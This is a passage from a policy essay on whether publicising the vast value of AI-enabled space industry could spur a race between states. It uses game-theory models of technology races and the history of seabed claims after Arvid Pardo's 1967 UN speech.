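American officials already have an argument for moving first in space. The Moon's south pole probably holds water ice, and the Belfer Center argues that reaching such places first can bring influence over who later gets access and resources. The United States has begun to act, with a 2015 law on space resources and NASA purchases of small amounts of lunar soil meant to build a legal precedent for such sales. But the advantage it hopes to keep is limited to influence over the rules and a good site near ice.

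Its budget fits that smaller ambition. The Apollo programme took more than 4 percent of federal spending in 1965, while NASA now gets about 0.4 percent. A government convinced that most of the solar system was open to be claimed would probably spend more.

At least one part of the US government has heard about the larger prize. When the FCC quoted SpaceX's line about a Kardashev II civilisation in February 2026, its staff explained in a footnote that such a civilisation can use all the energy output of its star, before turning to radio frequencies. By the time the FCC gave its approval in November, its chairman, Brendan Carr, was celebrating that SpaceX and its competitors would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". The FCC considered the effects on astronomy and the environment to be outside its jurisdiction, and the question of who should control the Sun's energy presumably is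 too.

The FCC's staff therefore read about the prize and defined it, but there is no sign that it affected what they did. An attention hazard is still possible with an audience like this one, because a respected outsider might persuade officials who already know about the prize that the footnote matters.

### China as its rivals describe it

China plans a lunar base by the mid-2030s and is seeking partners for the research station it is developing with Russia. It also has orbital computing projects. Shi and Christensen list a planned constellation of 2,800 satellites from ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, and a Beijing start-up that reportedly has $8.4 billion in credit lines but currently plans only 16 satellites.

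Much of the English-language discussion of what Chinese leaders want comes from American strategists. In *AI+ Space*, Bajraktari credits Beijing with a comprehensive strategy for dominance in space. He runs the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and was summarising its December 2025 summit in Washington on how the United States could stay ahead. Participants in such an event have every reason to make China look ambitious, but the aims he describes are fairly ordinary. He says China wants its lunar programme to bring diplomatic influence over international standards by 2035 and an advantage in the market.

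That evidence is enough to place China on the value and action steps, and probably to show that it believes early arrivals shape the rules. But it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think about AI-driven industry in space. Chinese officials can read SpaceX's prospectus and have good reason to. They might learn less from it about space than about what an American company intends to do.

### People who already want to be first

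At Bajraktari's summit, Space Force commanders, company founders and national security experts talked a good deal about dominance. They also expected AI to speed up competition between companies through better robots, orbital data centres and manufacturing in space. But in his summary, Bajraktari values the whole market at about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and he doesn't mention machines that build more machines or the Sun's total energy output.

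People outside the military also talk about laying claim to space. On a panel at South by Southwest in Texas in March 2024, the investor Kirsten Bartok Touw said that "the first companies up there to lay claim" would be the furthest ahead. Another panellist, A.J. Crabill, who works on the governance of city school districts, argued that whoever has the resources ends up making the rules, so people who want space governance to follow their values "have to be there first in a powerful way". Grindlinger (2024) reported the discussion for the New York Academy of Sciences in *Rule Makers and Breakers in the Space Race for Off-Earth Resources*.

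Crabill favored arriving first because he thought it was the way to bring other people into a coalition, not because he was greedy for asteroids. If someone with no stake in the industry reaches that conclusion about ordinary lunar mining, an advocate of restraint can expect others to reach it about the Sun. His argument gets stronger as the prize grows, because the rules then cover more.

Strategists of this kind probably pose a greater risk than people who have never thought about space. They already think in terms of a race and believe that an early lead lasts, so the only thing they have left to learn is how much there is to win.

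### Why hardly anyone discusses limits

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, August 2025), William MacAskill wrote that proposals for governing expansion into space could be popular and effective if the relevant parties took them seriously. He wrote that they don't, presumably because they consider very rapid expansion "vanishingly unlikely within 10–30 years".

Six months later Musk was writing about self-growing bases on the Moon, so not everyone who matters still ignores large-scale expansion. But MacAskill's observation was about proposals to govern it, and that still looks right. When SpaceX applied for a million satellites, critics raised serious problems, including collisions, pollution from satellites burning up in the atmosphere and damage to the night sky, none of which concerns how much sunlight one owner may collect. The American government has not even settled which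 agency should oversee new kinds of activity in orbit. Shi and Christensen report that the Commerce Department has proposed a voluntary certificate, while the House of Representatives has not advanced a bill to give any agency the power to regulate such activity.

MacAskill's explanation is a guess, and other explanations are possible. SpaceX leads the field and has little reason to propose limits on itself. Regulators tend to stick to the questions their statutes assign them. Musk has missed so many of his own deadlines that officials can easily dismiss what he says about the Moon.

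If MacAskill is right about the cause, though, the belief that rapid expansion is almost impossible keeps governments from racing for it as well as from negotiating over it. An advocate who convinces a government that expansion could come within 20 years removes its reason for ignoring the subject, but also one of its reasons for not racing. Publicity can't easily avoid the second effect unless it also gives the government something to do other than race.

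### When a company knows and governments do not

One company has currently thought about what could be gained by claiming space far more openly than the governments that license it. It is unclear whether this is more dangerous than if everyone knew the stakes.

If governments aren't paying attention, a company's head start could grow. Governments that don't see what is at stake will also grant permissions too easily, as the FCC arguably did, and by the time they notice, the company may have precedents and investors on its side.

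While only SpaceX takes the largest prize in space seriously, nobody is cutting corners to get there first. SpaceX also depends heavily on the American government. It needs FCC licences, and in 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the main national security programme. The government would find it awkward to discipline its main launch provider, but it could still stop SpaceX from building an industry in space. It would lose much of that power once SpaceX had factories in space that no longer needed supplies from Earth.

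The imbalance in knowledge matters little today, but it would matter a great deal if it lasted until self-replicating industry worked. It would be worse than shared knowledge if the main danger is that one owner takes nearly everything, and better if the main danger is haste and conflict between states.

A third possibility, perhaps the most likely if advocates of restraint keep quiet, is that governments could gradually come to accept SpaceX's account, in which the Sun's energy is there for whoever builds fastest and an American company is ahead. Carr already talks about SpaceX's satellites as part of a national lead. American and Chinese officials would then know about the prize without having heard any proposal for sharing it or leaving it alone.

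### How much of the message would be news

| Actor | Value | AI makes it fast | Early lead lasts | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and Musk | Yes, up to the Sun's whole output | Yes | Yes, in rockets and satellites | Starship and a licence for a million satellites |
| Blue Origin | Yes | Unclear | Probably, for orbits | Application for 51,600 satellites |
| Google | Yes, for sunlight in orbit | Unclear | Unclear | Design for 81 satellites |
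| OpenAI's chief | Yes | Probably | Unclear | A passing remark |
| US government | Yes, on the scale of an ordinary industry | Partly, for data centres | Yes, for rules and lunar sites | $20 billion outpost and the 2015 law |
| China | Yes | Unclear | Probably, for standards | Lunar base and orbital computing projects |
| American strategists | Yes, about a trillion dollars | Partly | Yes | Lobbying for more investment |

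Almost nothing in the message would be new to Musk, so staying silent to keep the idea from him would be pointless. The only part he may not have considered is how other countries would respond to someone trying to take most of the Sun's energy output.

Bezos, Altman and Google's leaders probably know roughly how large the prize is. The argument that an early lead in space could become permanent might still be new to them. That argument is more sensitive than the amount of energy at stake, because they have the money to act on it and rockets or AI that could be useful in a race.

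Publicity would give the American government more usable information than anyone else. The government already believes that space is valuable and that being first brings influence, but it is thinking about a lunar base and a trillion-dollar industry. It would learn that AI could make the prize billions of times larger within the careers of current officials. The same is probably true of China, though this is much less certain. Some officials in both countries have surely seen the idea in SpaceX's statements, where they can treat it as a sales pitch. The same argument from independent researchers would be much harder to dismiss.

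## How a public message could cause a race

A public message could cause a race to claim space in roughly three steps. First, officials would have to raise their estimate of what there is to gain, say from a trillion-dollar industry to most of the Sun's energy output. That alone wouldn't make a government hurry. Officials would then have to worry that rivals had heard the same message and might act on it. Finally, companies, legislators and generals at home would have to start calling the situation a race, which would make a leader who held back seem willing to lose.

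Any step in this chain can fail. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. Rendall et al. think this complacency may make a preventive war less likely, but that it also leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. As MacAskill suggested, policymakers seem to dismiss rapid expansion into space in the same way.

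If governments do take the message seriously, fear of rivals probably matters more than desire for the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a repeated game and could develop a technology safely or take an unsafe option. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were falling behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their general willingness to take risks explained less of their behavior than these circumstances did. This pattern comes from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so it is only modest evidence about governments.

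### A two-player example

Suppose two countries can each show restraint or grab what they can in space. The numbers below are illustrative and represent how much one country values each outcome.

| | The other restrains | The other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 50 | 5 |
| **It grabs** | 80 | 30 |

Grabbing is always better here. It brings 80 instead of 50 if the other country holds back, and 30 instead of 5 if the other grabs. So both grab and get 30 each, although each would get 50 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the same structure in the usual case for racing to build human-level AI, but argues that this case assumes the wrong payoffs. If the payoffs in space were like this, a public message could do little extra harm where countries already understood them, because those countries would be grabbing anyway.

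Now suppose that other countries can detect a lone grabber and punish it, so that it ends up with 45 instead of 80. Restraining together is now better than grabbing alone, but restraining alone is still the worst outcome. This is an assurance game, in which each country prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will hold back too. If *p* is the probability that the other country restrains, restraint is worth 50*p* + 5(1 − *p*) and grabbing is worth 45*p* + 30(1 − *p*). Restraint pays when

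*p* ≥ 25/(25 + 5) ≈ 83%

A country loses 25 by showing restraint when the other grabs (30 − 5) and gains 5 by showing restraint when the other does too (50 − 45).

A message that stresses the first-mover advantage shrinks the gain from holding back when the other country does too. If it persuades both countries that a lone grabber would end up with 49, that gain falls from 5 to 1, and each country needs to be 25/26 sure, or about 96 percent, that the other will hold back. Few governments are that sure of a rival. If both come to think a lone grabber would get more than 50, no amount of trust is enough, and they are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

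Stressing the size of the prize, by contrast, leaves the threshold at 83 percent, because if every payoff doubles, the 25 and the 5 both double. In this example, then, the damage comes from telling countries that they gain by going first.

That result depends on every payoff growing together, including the penalty. The lone grabber's 45 is 80 minus a penalty of 35. If the prize grows by more than a sixth while the penalty stays at 35, grabbing alone beats restraining together. A fine or a lost launch licence is a fixed penalty, but the penalty of having to give up whatever you took grows with the prize. The size of the prize can also matter for a government that has never thought space was worth much effort. It isn't yet weighing whether to grab or hold back, and might start if it heard a big enough estimate.

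*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a similar choice between racing for superintelligence and pausing. It measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely, so states will more readily risk the same catastrophe for a bigger prize. A smaller winner's advantage leaves more room for a stable mutual pause, as in the example. In the model, states are also more inclined to race when they are confident the technology can be built. Convincing governments that large-scale industry in space is feasible could have the same effect.

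An advocate can also lower the threshold by making it less frightening to come second. If a country that held back alone expected to get 20 instead of 5, it would need to be only 67 percent sure that its rival would also hold back. Even a small share of the Sun's output would be plenty for any country. But that would probably not reassure a government that cares mainly about its power relative to its rival, because a country with a thousandth of the Sun's output could still be at the mercy of one with the rest.

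### Why it matters who else has heard

A public message can set off a race that private briefings would not, because it creates what game theorists call common knowledge. Each government hears the message and also knows that its rival has heard it, that the rival knows this too, and so on.

Suppose each country in the example thinks there is a 3 percent chance that the other will grab no matter what. A researcher privately convinces one of them that a lone grabber would get 49. That country now needs to be 96 percent sure that its rival will restrain itself, and it is 97 percent sure, so it restrains itself too. If the researcher makes the same argument in a newspaper, the country also has to consider whether the argument tempted its rival. Suppose it sees an extra 5 percent chance that the rival was tempted enough to grab. It is now only 92 percent sure, so it grabs. The rival can work all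 this out, which gives it another reason to grab.

Even a country that thinks the argument is nonsense can be drawn into the race. It still expects a lone grabber to get 45, so it will hold back if it is at least 83 percent sure that its rival will too. But if it sees a one-in-five chance that the rival believes the argument and will act on it, it can be at most 80 percent sure, so it races too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms scaling up a dangerous technology, has a similar result. Once firms doubt that their rivals are rational, a ruinous race may occur in every equilibrium.

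Outsiders can exploit this kind of fear. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* models two players who must each act like a hawk or a dove without fully knowing the other's situation, while an extremist sends a public message to both. A hawkish extremist can push both players towards conflict and leave them worse off if each becomes more hawkish when it expects the other to be hawkish. The extremist can't manipulate them if each backs down instead. Space would be more like the second case if both countries expected a clash to leave them with less than the 5 they would get by yielding.

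According to Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace*, Baliga and Sjöström's work on provocateurs grew out of discussions about the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war. An advocate of restraint in space wants the opposite of what a provocateur wants, but a foreign government may hear from both that the prize is enormous and that its rival now knows it. Baliga and Sjöström also found that the two sides can sometimes avoid escalation by talking to each other. Common knowledge of the stakes helps, since governments can't easily negotiate about something each pretends not to have noticed.

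Private briefings are also risky, because a government that thinks it alone understands the stakes has a reason to start claiming space quietly.

### Racing to the Precipice

Worries about information and racing often draw on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

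A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward that rival. If *e* is 1, the team thinks the rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If *µ* is large, ability matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses Δ/*e*, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. So a team that knows it is only just ahead takes very few precautions.

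For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and importance of ability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". But in the bottom row, where cutting corners helps a lot and enmity is moderate, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own. Extra competitors usually make things worse. With five teams instead of two, the 0 percent in the top row becomes 60 percent.

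The information in the model is about how capable the rivals are, so this result doesn't prove that publicizing the cosmic stakes is dangerous. The teams already know what the prize is worth, and its size has no effect because the model always sets the value of success at 1. A message about first movers would change *e*, by persuading teams that the loser gets nothing. As in the two-player example, that belief makes the race more dangerous. When *µ* is 2 and everyone's capability is public, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 23 to 42 percent.

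The result about capabilities also has a large exception. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model so that luck can decide the winner. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, which lowers the risk by more than states discovering they are close raises it.

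Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate this with the Cold War. In the 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that the United States might not have taken such a risky course if the Soviet Union had backed up its boasts. Sputnik, by contrast, was a real and public achievement, but it showed that the two countries were close in the race, so the Americans sped up.

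How decisive a race for space would be depends largely on how quickly industry there doubles, so an advocate who says it will double every month is telling governments that the race would be highly decisive. Publishing a ranking of national space programmes comes closer to what *Racing to the Precipice* warns about. Such a ranking might or might not calm anyone, depending on the gap it showed. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a laggard that is not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

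Other parts of these models fit space badly. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the teams are already racing, so its model can show how careless they will be but not whether a message would make them start. The model also has a single winner, although several countries could divide the solar system. In the model, a failed AI project harms everyone, but a failed asteroid factory would mostly harm its owner. The closest equivalents in space to that shared disaster are a war or a settlement that nobody can undo, and neither depends on engineering safety in the way the model assumes.

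### When everyone calls it a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of an actual race to develop AI from the risks of talking about AI as a race. The risks they consider include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They accept that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as China's announcement of ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. They also ask what researchers can do about this rhetoric, and explore ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage collaboration. The person who asked Harack about the asteroid poster was probably half remembering this argument.

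In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether an unassailable lead was achievable, then wrote "Beliefs matter". A country that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma will act as if it is, even if the real payoffs favour restraint. Katja Grace, who researches the effects of advanced AI, makes a related point about AI companies in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She accepts that they are going fast and say they are racing, but doubts that speed is clearly good even for them.

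The word "race" also helps people who want something from their government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used it since 2017. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the story of an arms race has limited regulation at home and reduced international initiatives to toothless statements of principle.

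Both are critics of the race story, and the Transformer article's author has written a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Their evidence that lobbyists use the word is strong. It is harder to say how much the word changed policy, because AI was also improving quickly and China had announced its aim to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

The evidence that this talk provoked China is weaker still. Transformer reports that China's main plan for using AI across its economy doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it is racing to superintelligence, though they fear it may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. So about nine years of American talk have not clearly drawn China into a race, but they may have weakened potential allies on safety there. At a conference in Shanghai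 in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

Domestic pressure could build faster over space. American strategists, SpaceX and the chairman of the FCC already talk about staying ahead there, and an advocate of restraint who described the cosmic stakes could give them a much larger prize to cite. Warning against a race might not help much, since it means repeating the word "race". Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that talking about AI as an arms race strengthens the story that participants have to compete, when they can instead talk, make commitments and check that others keep them.

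### Would a race be bad?

The two-player example assumes that a race would leave both countries worse off, with 30 each instead of 50. If competition brought cheap energy and new technology so much sooner that each got 60, there would be no reason to prevent the race. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race for AI supremacy, treats the question of when developers will choose unsafe methods separately from the question of when doing so harms society.

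War is the most obvious danger. States have sometimes attacked a rival because they feared it was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, but think either might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage. A rapidly growing industry in space could create the same fear, and a country that wanted to stop it would be under pressure to act before it grew further.

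Haste is dangerous even without a war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Robert Kennedy's judgment that the United States would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had been forced to decide within a day. Governments racing for space might have to decide just as quickly who owns the asteroids or whether to launch self-replicating probes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI could store a regime's values and carry them out indefinitely, because AI supporters, unlike human ones, need never change their minds. A government that claimed space in a hurry could therefore fix whatever values it held at the time, before anyone had thought much about what space should be for.

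Publicity might do harm long before anyone reaches an asteroid. If transformative AI is the way to reach the resources in space, a government that learned what was at stake would have one more reason to build AI quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing to superintelligence leaves less time and money for safety research and makes it harder for China and the United States to cooperate, which increases the risk that humanity loses control of AI. I think this is the most serious way publicity could backfire, because governments can act on that incentive now.

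The argument that competition would bring the benefits of space sooner hardly matters for the very long run. Waiting ten years would use up about a hundred-millionth of the roughly one billion years for which Earth is likely to remain habitable. Delay matters more to people alive today, who might miss out on cheap energy or medical advances. But many of those benefits would come from AI and industry on Earth, which a restraint agreement about space could leave unrestricted.

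Others argue that if there is going to be a race, their own side should win it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that authoritarian countries might grow their industry faster, because they can reinvest more of their output and may care less about environmental rules. Power could then shift away from democracies, perhaps decisively. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead in AI, partly so that it could give up some of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate from a position of strength. An American government with a large lead in space could similarly offer to share it.

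Rendall and colleagues raise several objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. China might attack before the United States had won, an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and a government that wins the race might not care about safety. Chinese officials can also make the same argument, since they have just as much reason to want their own side to lead. Each government's attempt to lead would give the other a reason to hurry.

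In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that if cooperation fails, the second-best outcome is for the good side to win. But he doubts that it would matter as much as people expect who wins, since a ruler with overwhelming technology would no longer need to oppress people for fear of revolt. This seems too optimistic to base policy on, because rulers also mistreat people for other reasons.

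A race also has to be compared with what would happen without one. In the example without penalties, a country that grabs alone gets 80 and leaves the other 5, for a total of 85. In a race, each gets 30, for a total of 60. The race wastes more, but the weaker country gets 30 instead of 5. Someone who mainly fears waste and war should therefore prefer that one country or company take most of the solar system unopposed, while someone who mainly fears permanent domination by a single power might prefer the race.

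## What publicity did to claims on the seabed and the Moon

Governments have twice tried to write rules for sharing the resources of a place that nobody owned or could yet mine. In 1967 a diplomat told the United Nations that the deep ocean floor held enough metal to last for thousands of years, and asked governments to share it before the strongest of them took it. In 1979 the UN approved a treaty that applied the same principle to the Moon. The aftermath of these two episodes may show whether publicizing a prize tends to start a race for it.

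### Pardo's speech

Arvid Pardo was the ambassador of Malta, which had been independent for three years. On 1 November 1967 he spoke to a committee of the General Assembly for more than three hours, according to Buttigieg (2016), in *Arvid Pardo*. Much of the speech was about manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal ore that lie on the ocean floor, usually under 1,500 to 6,000 metres of water. The transcript of the morning session, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), contains his estimates for the Pacific alone:

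| Metal | Amount in Pacific nodules | How long it would last at 1960 consumption | How long known land reserves would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 billion tons | 400,000 years | 100 years |
| Cobalt | 5.2 billion tons | 200,000 years | 40 years |
| Nickel | 14.7 billion tons | 150,000 years | 100 years |
| Copper | 7.9 billion tons | 6,000 years | 40 years |

Pardo added that a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 to mine, ship and process, and would yield metal worth $40 to $100. He said commercial mining was imminent and that, without new rules, there would be a "competitive scramble" for the ocean floor, bigger than the colonial scramble for Africa and Asia, and some countries might try to use it to gain "near-unbreakable world dominance". Advocates of restraint in space now make almost the same argument about the solar system.

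His remedy was a treaty that would make the seabed beyond national limits the "common heritage of mankind". No state could own it, an international agency would manage it, and the profits would go mainly to poor countries. He also wanted governments to freeze their claims until they had agreed on those limits. His motives were mixed. Galindo (2026), in *International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage*, reports that Pardo later admitted his first aim was to put Malta on the map and his second was to have the new agency's headquarters there.

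Pardo would have preferred to avoid the military uses of the seabed, which he called a "somewhat sensitive subject", but he reasoned that his silence wouldn't stop governments from thinking about them. He then described missile defences on undersea mountain ranges and devices on the ocean floor that could track submarines. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, so this part of the speech doesn't seem to have backfired.

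### How his figures held up

Pardo took his figures from a 1965 book by John Mero, who also founded a company to exploit the seabed. Mero's calculation can't have been conservative, though Pardo described it that way. Pardo quoted estimates for the total weight of Pacific nodules that ranged from 90 billion to 1.7 trillion tons. The manganese alone, at 358 billion tons, would weigh about four times as much as all the nodules in the lowest estimate, so Mero must have used a figure near the top of the range. Pardo relied on someone who stood to profit from the numbers, and people who cite a rocket company's prospectus could easily make the same mistake.

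The nodules are real and plentiful, with a conservative estimate from Carbon Brief of more than 21 billion tonnes in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where they are most concentrated. Pardo's claim that they were forming faster than the world was using several of their metals was more misleading. *Ocean Minerals* explains that a nodule grows only a few millimetres in a million years. The whole ocean may produce minerals faster than people would mine them, but any mine would strip one small area far faster than it could recover.

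Pardo's worst error was about timing. In 1968 he wrote that most of the ocean floor might be open to exploitation within five years, and Mero's book led others to expect profitable mining between 1976 and 1986. Nobody has mined nodules commercially yet. According to Galindo, experts in the 1970s mostly thought the technology would work, but costs stayed high and demand for the metals didn't grow enough to cover them.

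### The rush had already started

Countries began claiming the seabed 22 years before Pardo's speech. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the United States had jurisdiction over the resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes away from the coast. The United States had just acquired the technology to exploit those resources. Hardly anyone objected to the proclamation, and Mexico, Panama, Argentina, Peru and many other countries made claims of their own.

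Some states went much further than Truman. The lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, whom Galindo quotes, complained in 1950 that states following the American example were also asserting sovereignty over the high seas. Chile and Peru had claimed zones of 200 nautical miles in 1947. In 1954 the Peruvian authorities fired on and captured a fishing fleet belonging to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Buttigieg reports that getting the boats back took a fine of more than $3 million.

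International law made the problem worse. A 1958 convention gave coastal states rights over the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper if they could exploit what was there. Read literally, the convention let a country's territory grow as its technology improved. By the time Pardo spoke, the countries around the North Sea had divided its seabed among themselves, and the United States was leasing tracts well beyond its territorial waters.

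Others had warned of a race before Pardo. In July 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said that countries must avoid "a race to grab and to hold the lands under the high seas". Several associations of lawyers and scholars had also proposed international control. Galindo concludes that Pardo stimulated a debate that already existed, and that his contribution lay in his eloquence, his timing and his choice to speak at the General Assembly.

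The countries best able to mine the seabed therefore learned little from the speech. The American delegation replied by repeating what Johnson had said. Small and newly independent states were more likely to learn of the riches from it, but they had no means of mining four kilometres down. A country can still claim a stretch of ocean before it is able to mine there, much as SpaceX could apply for a million satellites long before it could build them.

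### Restraint in deep water, claims near the coast

The speech prompted governments to discuss the seabed. Within seven weeks the General Assembly had set up a committee of 35 states to study it. A year later, according to UN General Assembly records, a delegate said the question had become "of great importance to the whole world".

In December 1969 the Assembly passed a resolution calling for a moratorium. Until an international system for the seabed existed, states and companies were to refrain from exploiting anything beyond national jurisdiction, and nobody was to recognise any claim there. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, and the industrialised countries were the main opponents. Assembly resolutions of this kind don't normally bind anyone, and this one also had a serious flaw. As Japan pointed out, nobody had agreed where national jurisdiction ended. The United States argued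 that the moratorium could therefore encourage coastal states to claim more, since it would no longer cover whatever they claimed. The United States wanted to protect its mining companies, but its argument was sound. A moratorium on claiming asteroids would have the same weakness if it let each country decide for itself what counted as a claim.

The 1970 declaration of principles was much more popular, passing by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. Under it, the deep seabed was the common heritage of mankind, no state or person could appropriate it, and a future treaty would govern mining and share out the benefits. The declaration didn't define where the deep seabed began or commit anyone to the powerful agency that Pardo wanted.

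Meanwhile, coastal states kept claiming more of the sea. Pardo had told poor coastal countries that it was an "utter illusion" to think they would gain from dividing up the ocean floor, because stronger countries would ignore their claims. Many of them, led by Latin American states, pressed for 200-mile zones anyway. Italy warned in 1972 that such zones could take away almost all the economic value of the common heritage. Afghanistan objected because it has no coast and would get no zone. The UN's 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea gave every coastal state the resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore. These zones cover more than a third of the ocean and contain most of its accessible oil.

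Pardo's speech may have hastened this by making a treaty more likely, since a country that expects a treaty to fix its boundaries has a reason to stake its claim before the negotiations finish. Galindo also thinks developing coastal states probably pushed for a strong seabed agency partly as a bargaining chip for larger zones. But fish and oil explain the claims better than nodules do, because coastal states could profit from them immediately. If any single event set off the rush, it was the Truman Proclamation, in which the country best able to exploit the seabed took some of it and nobody stopped it. That fits the experiment in which players took more risks after seeing an opponent do so.

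### The fight over how to share

The promise of enormous wealth also made it harder to agree on the rules. In the negotiations of the 1970s, developing countries wanted an International Seabed Authority that would do the mining itself and distribute the profits. Industrialised countries wanted the Authority only to license private companies. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, offered a compromise in which companies would mine alongside the Authority's own firm, the Enterprise, which the United States would help finance.

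The Enterprise would also need mining technology. The 1982 convention obliged private companies to transfer theirs on fair commercial terms if the Authority had trouble acquiring it elsewhere, and a clause proposed by Brazil required them to do the same for developing countries that wanted to mine. The duty to transfer technology was one of the main reasons the United States, by then under President Reagan, voted against the convention. American lawyers argued that mining the deep seabed was one of the traditional freedoms of the high seas, so the United States could do it without joining.

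Governments took another twelve years to repair the damage. In 1994, after long consultations, they adopted a second agreement that in effect removed the duty to transfer technology. Most industrialised countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention. Buttigieg thinks governments abandoned the philosophy behind the common heritage for political reasons when they adopted the 1994 agreement. The agreement probably also saved the convention, because the Authority would otherwise have had few members capable of mining.

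The legal scholar Surabhi Ranganathan blames Pardo for some of this conflict. In a passage that Galindo quotes, Ranganathan calls his account optimistic at best and "irresponsible in exacerbating existing developed/developing tensions". Galindo replies that this overrates Pardo, who had little influence on the later negotiations. Mero's book would have raised expectations without him, and poorer countries were already demanding a fairer world economy. Even so, delegates spent much of the 1970s arguing over how to divide nonexistent profits that Pardo had helped persuade them to expect.

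### The United States goes its own way

The convention's members have kept to it fairly well. Carbon Brief reports that the Authority has given 16 countries contracts to explore the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, and members are still negotiating the rules for mining. But they haven't had to give up much, since no one has shown that mining nodules would be profitable.

The United States is now testing the agreement from outside. In 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, began applying under a US law on seabed minerals for a licence and permit to mine in international waters. It expects a decision by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The government has already certified its application for an exploration licence, which conservation groups challenged in court in September. The groups say officials withheld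 documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., cleared an early stage of the same process in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

The government has also awarded its first leases for seabed mineral exploration in American waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. One company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). That is about 19 cents an acre, which suggests that investors still think seabed mining is unlikely to be profitable.

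It is hard to blame any of this on a speech from 1967. The Trump administration wants supplies of critical minerals, and the United States never accepted the convention. An agreement on restraint in space would face the same difficulty if the United States stayed out, since it could soon have almost all of the world's launch capacity.

### The Moon Agreement

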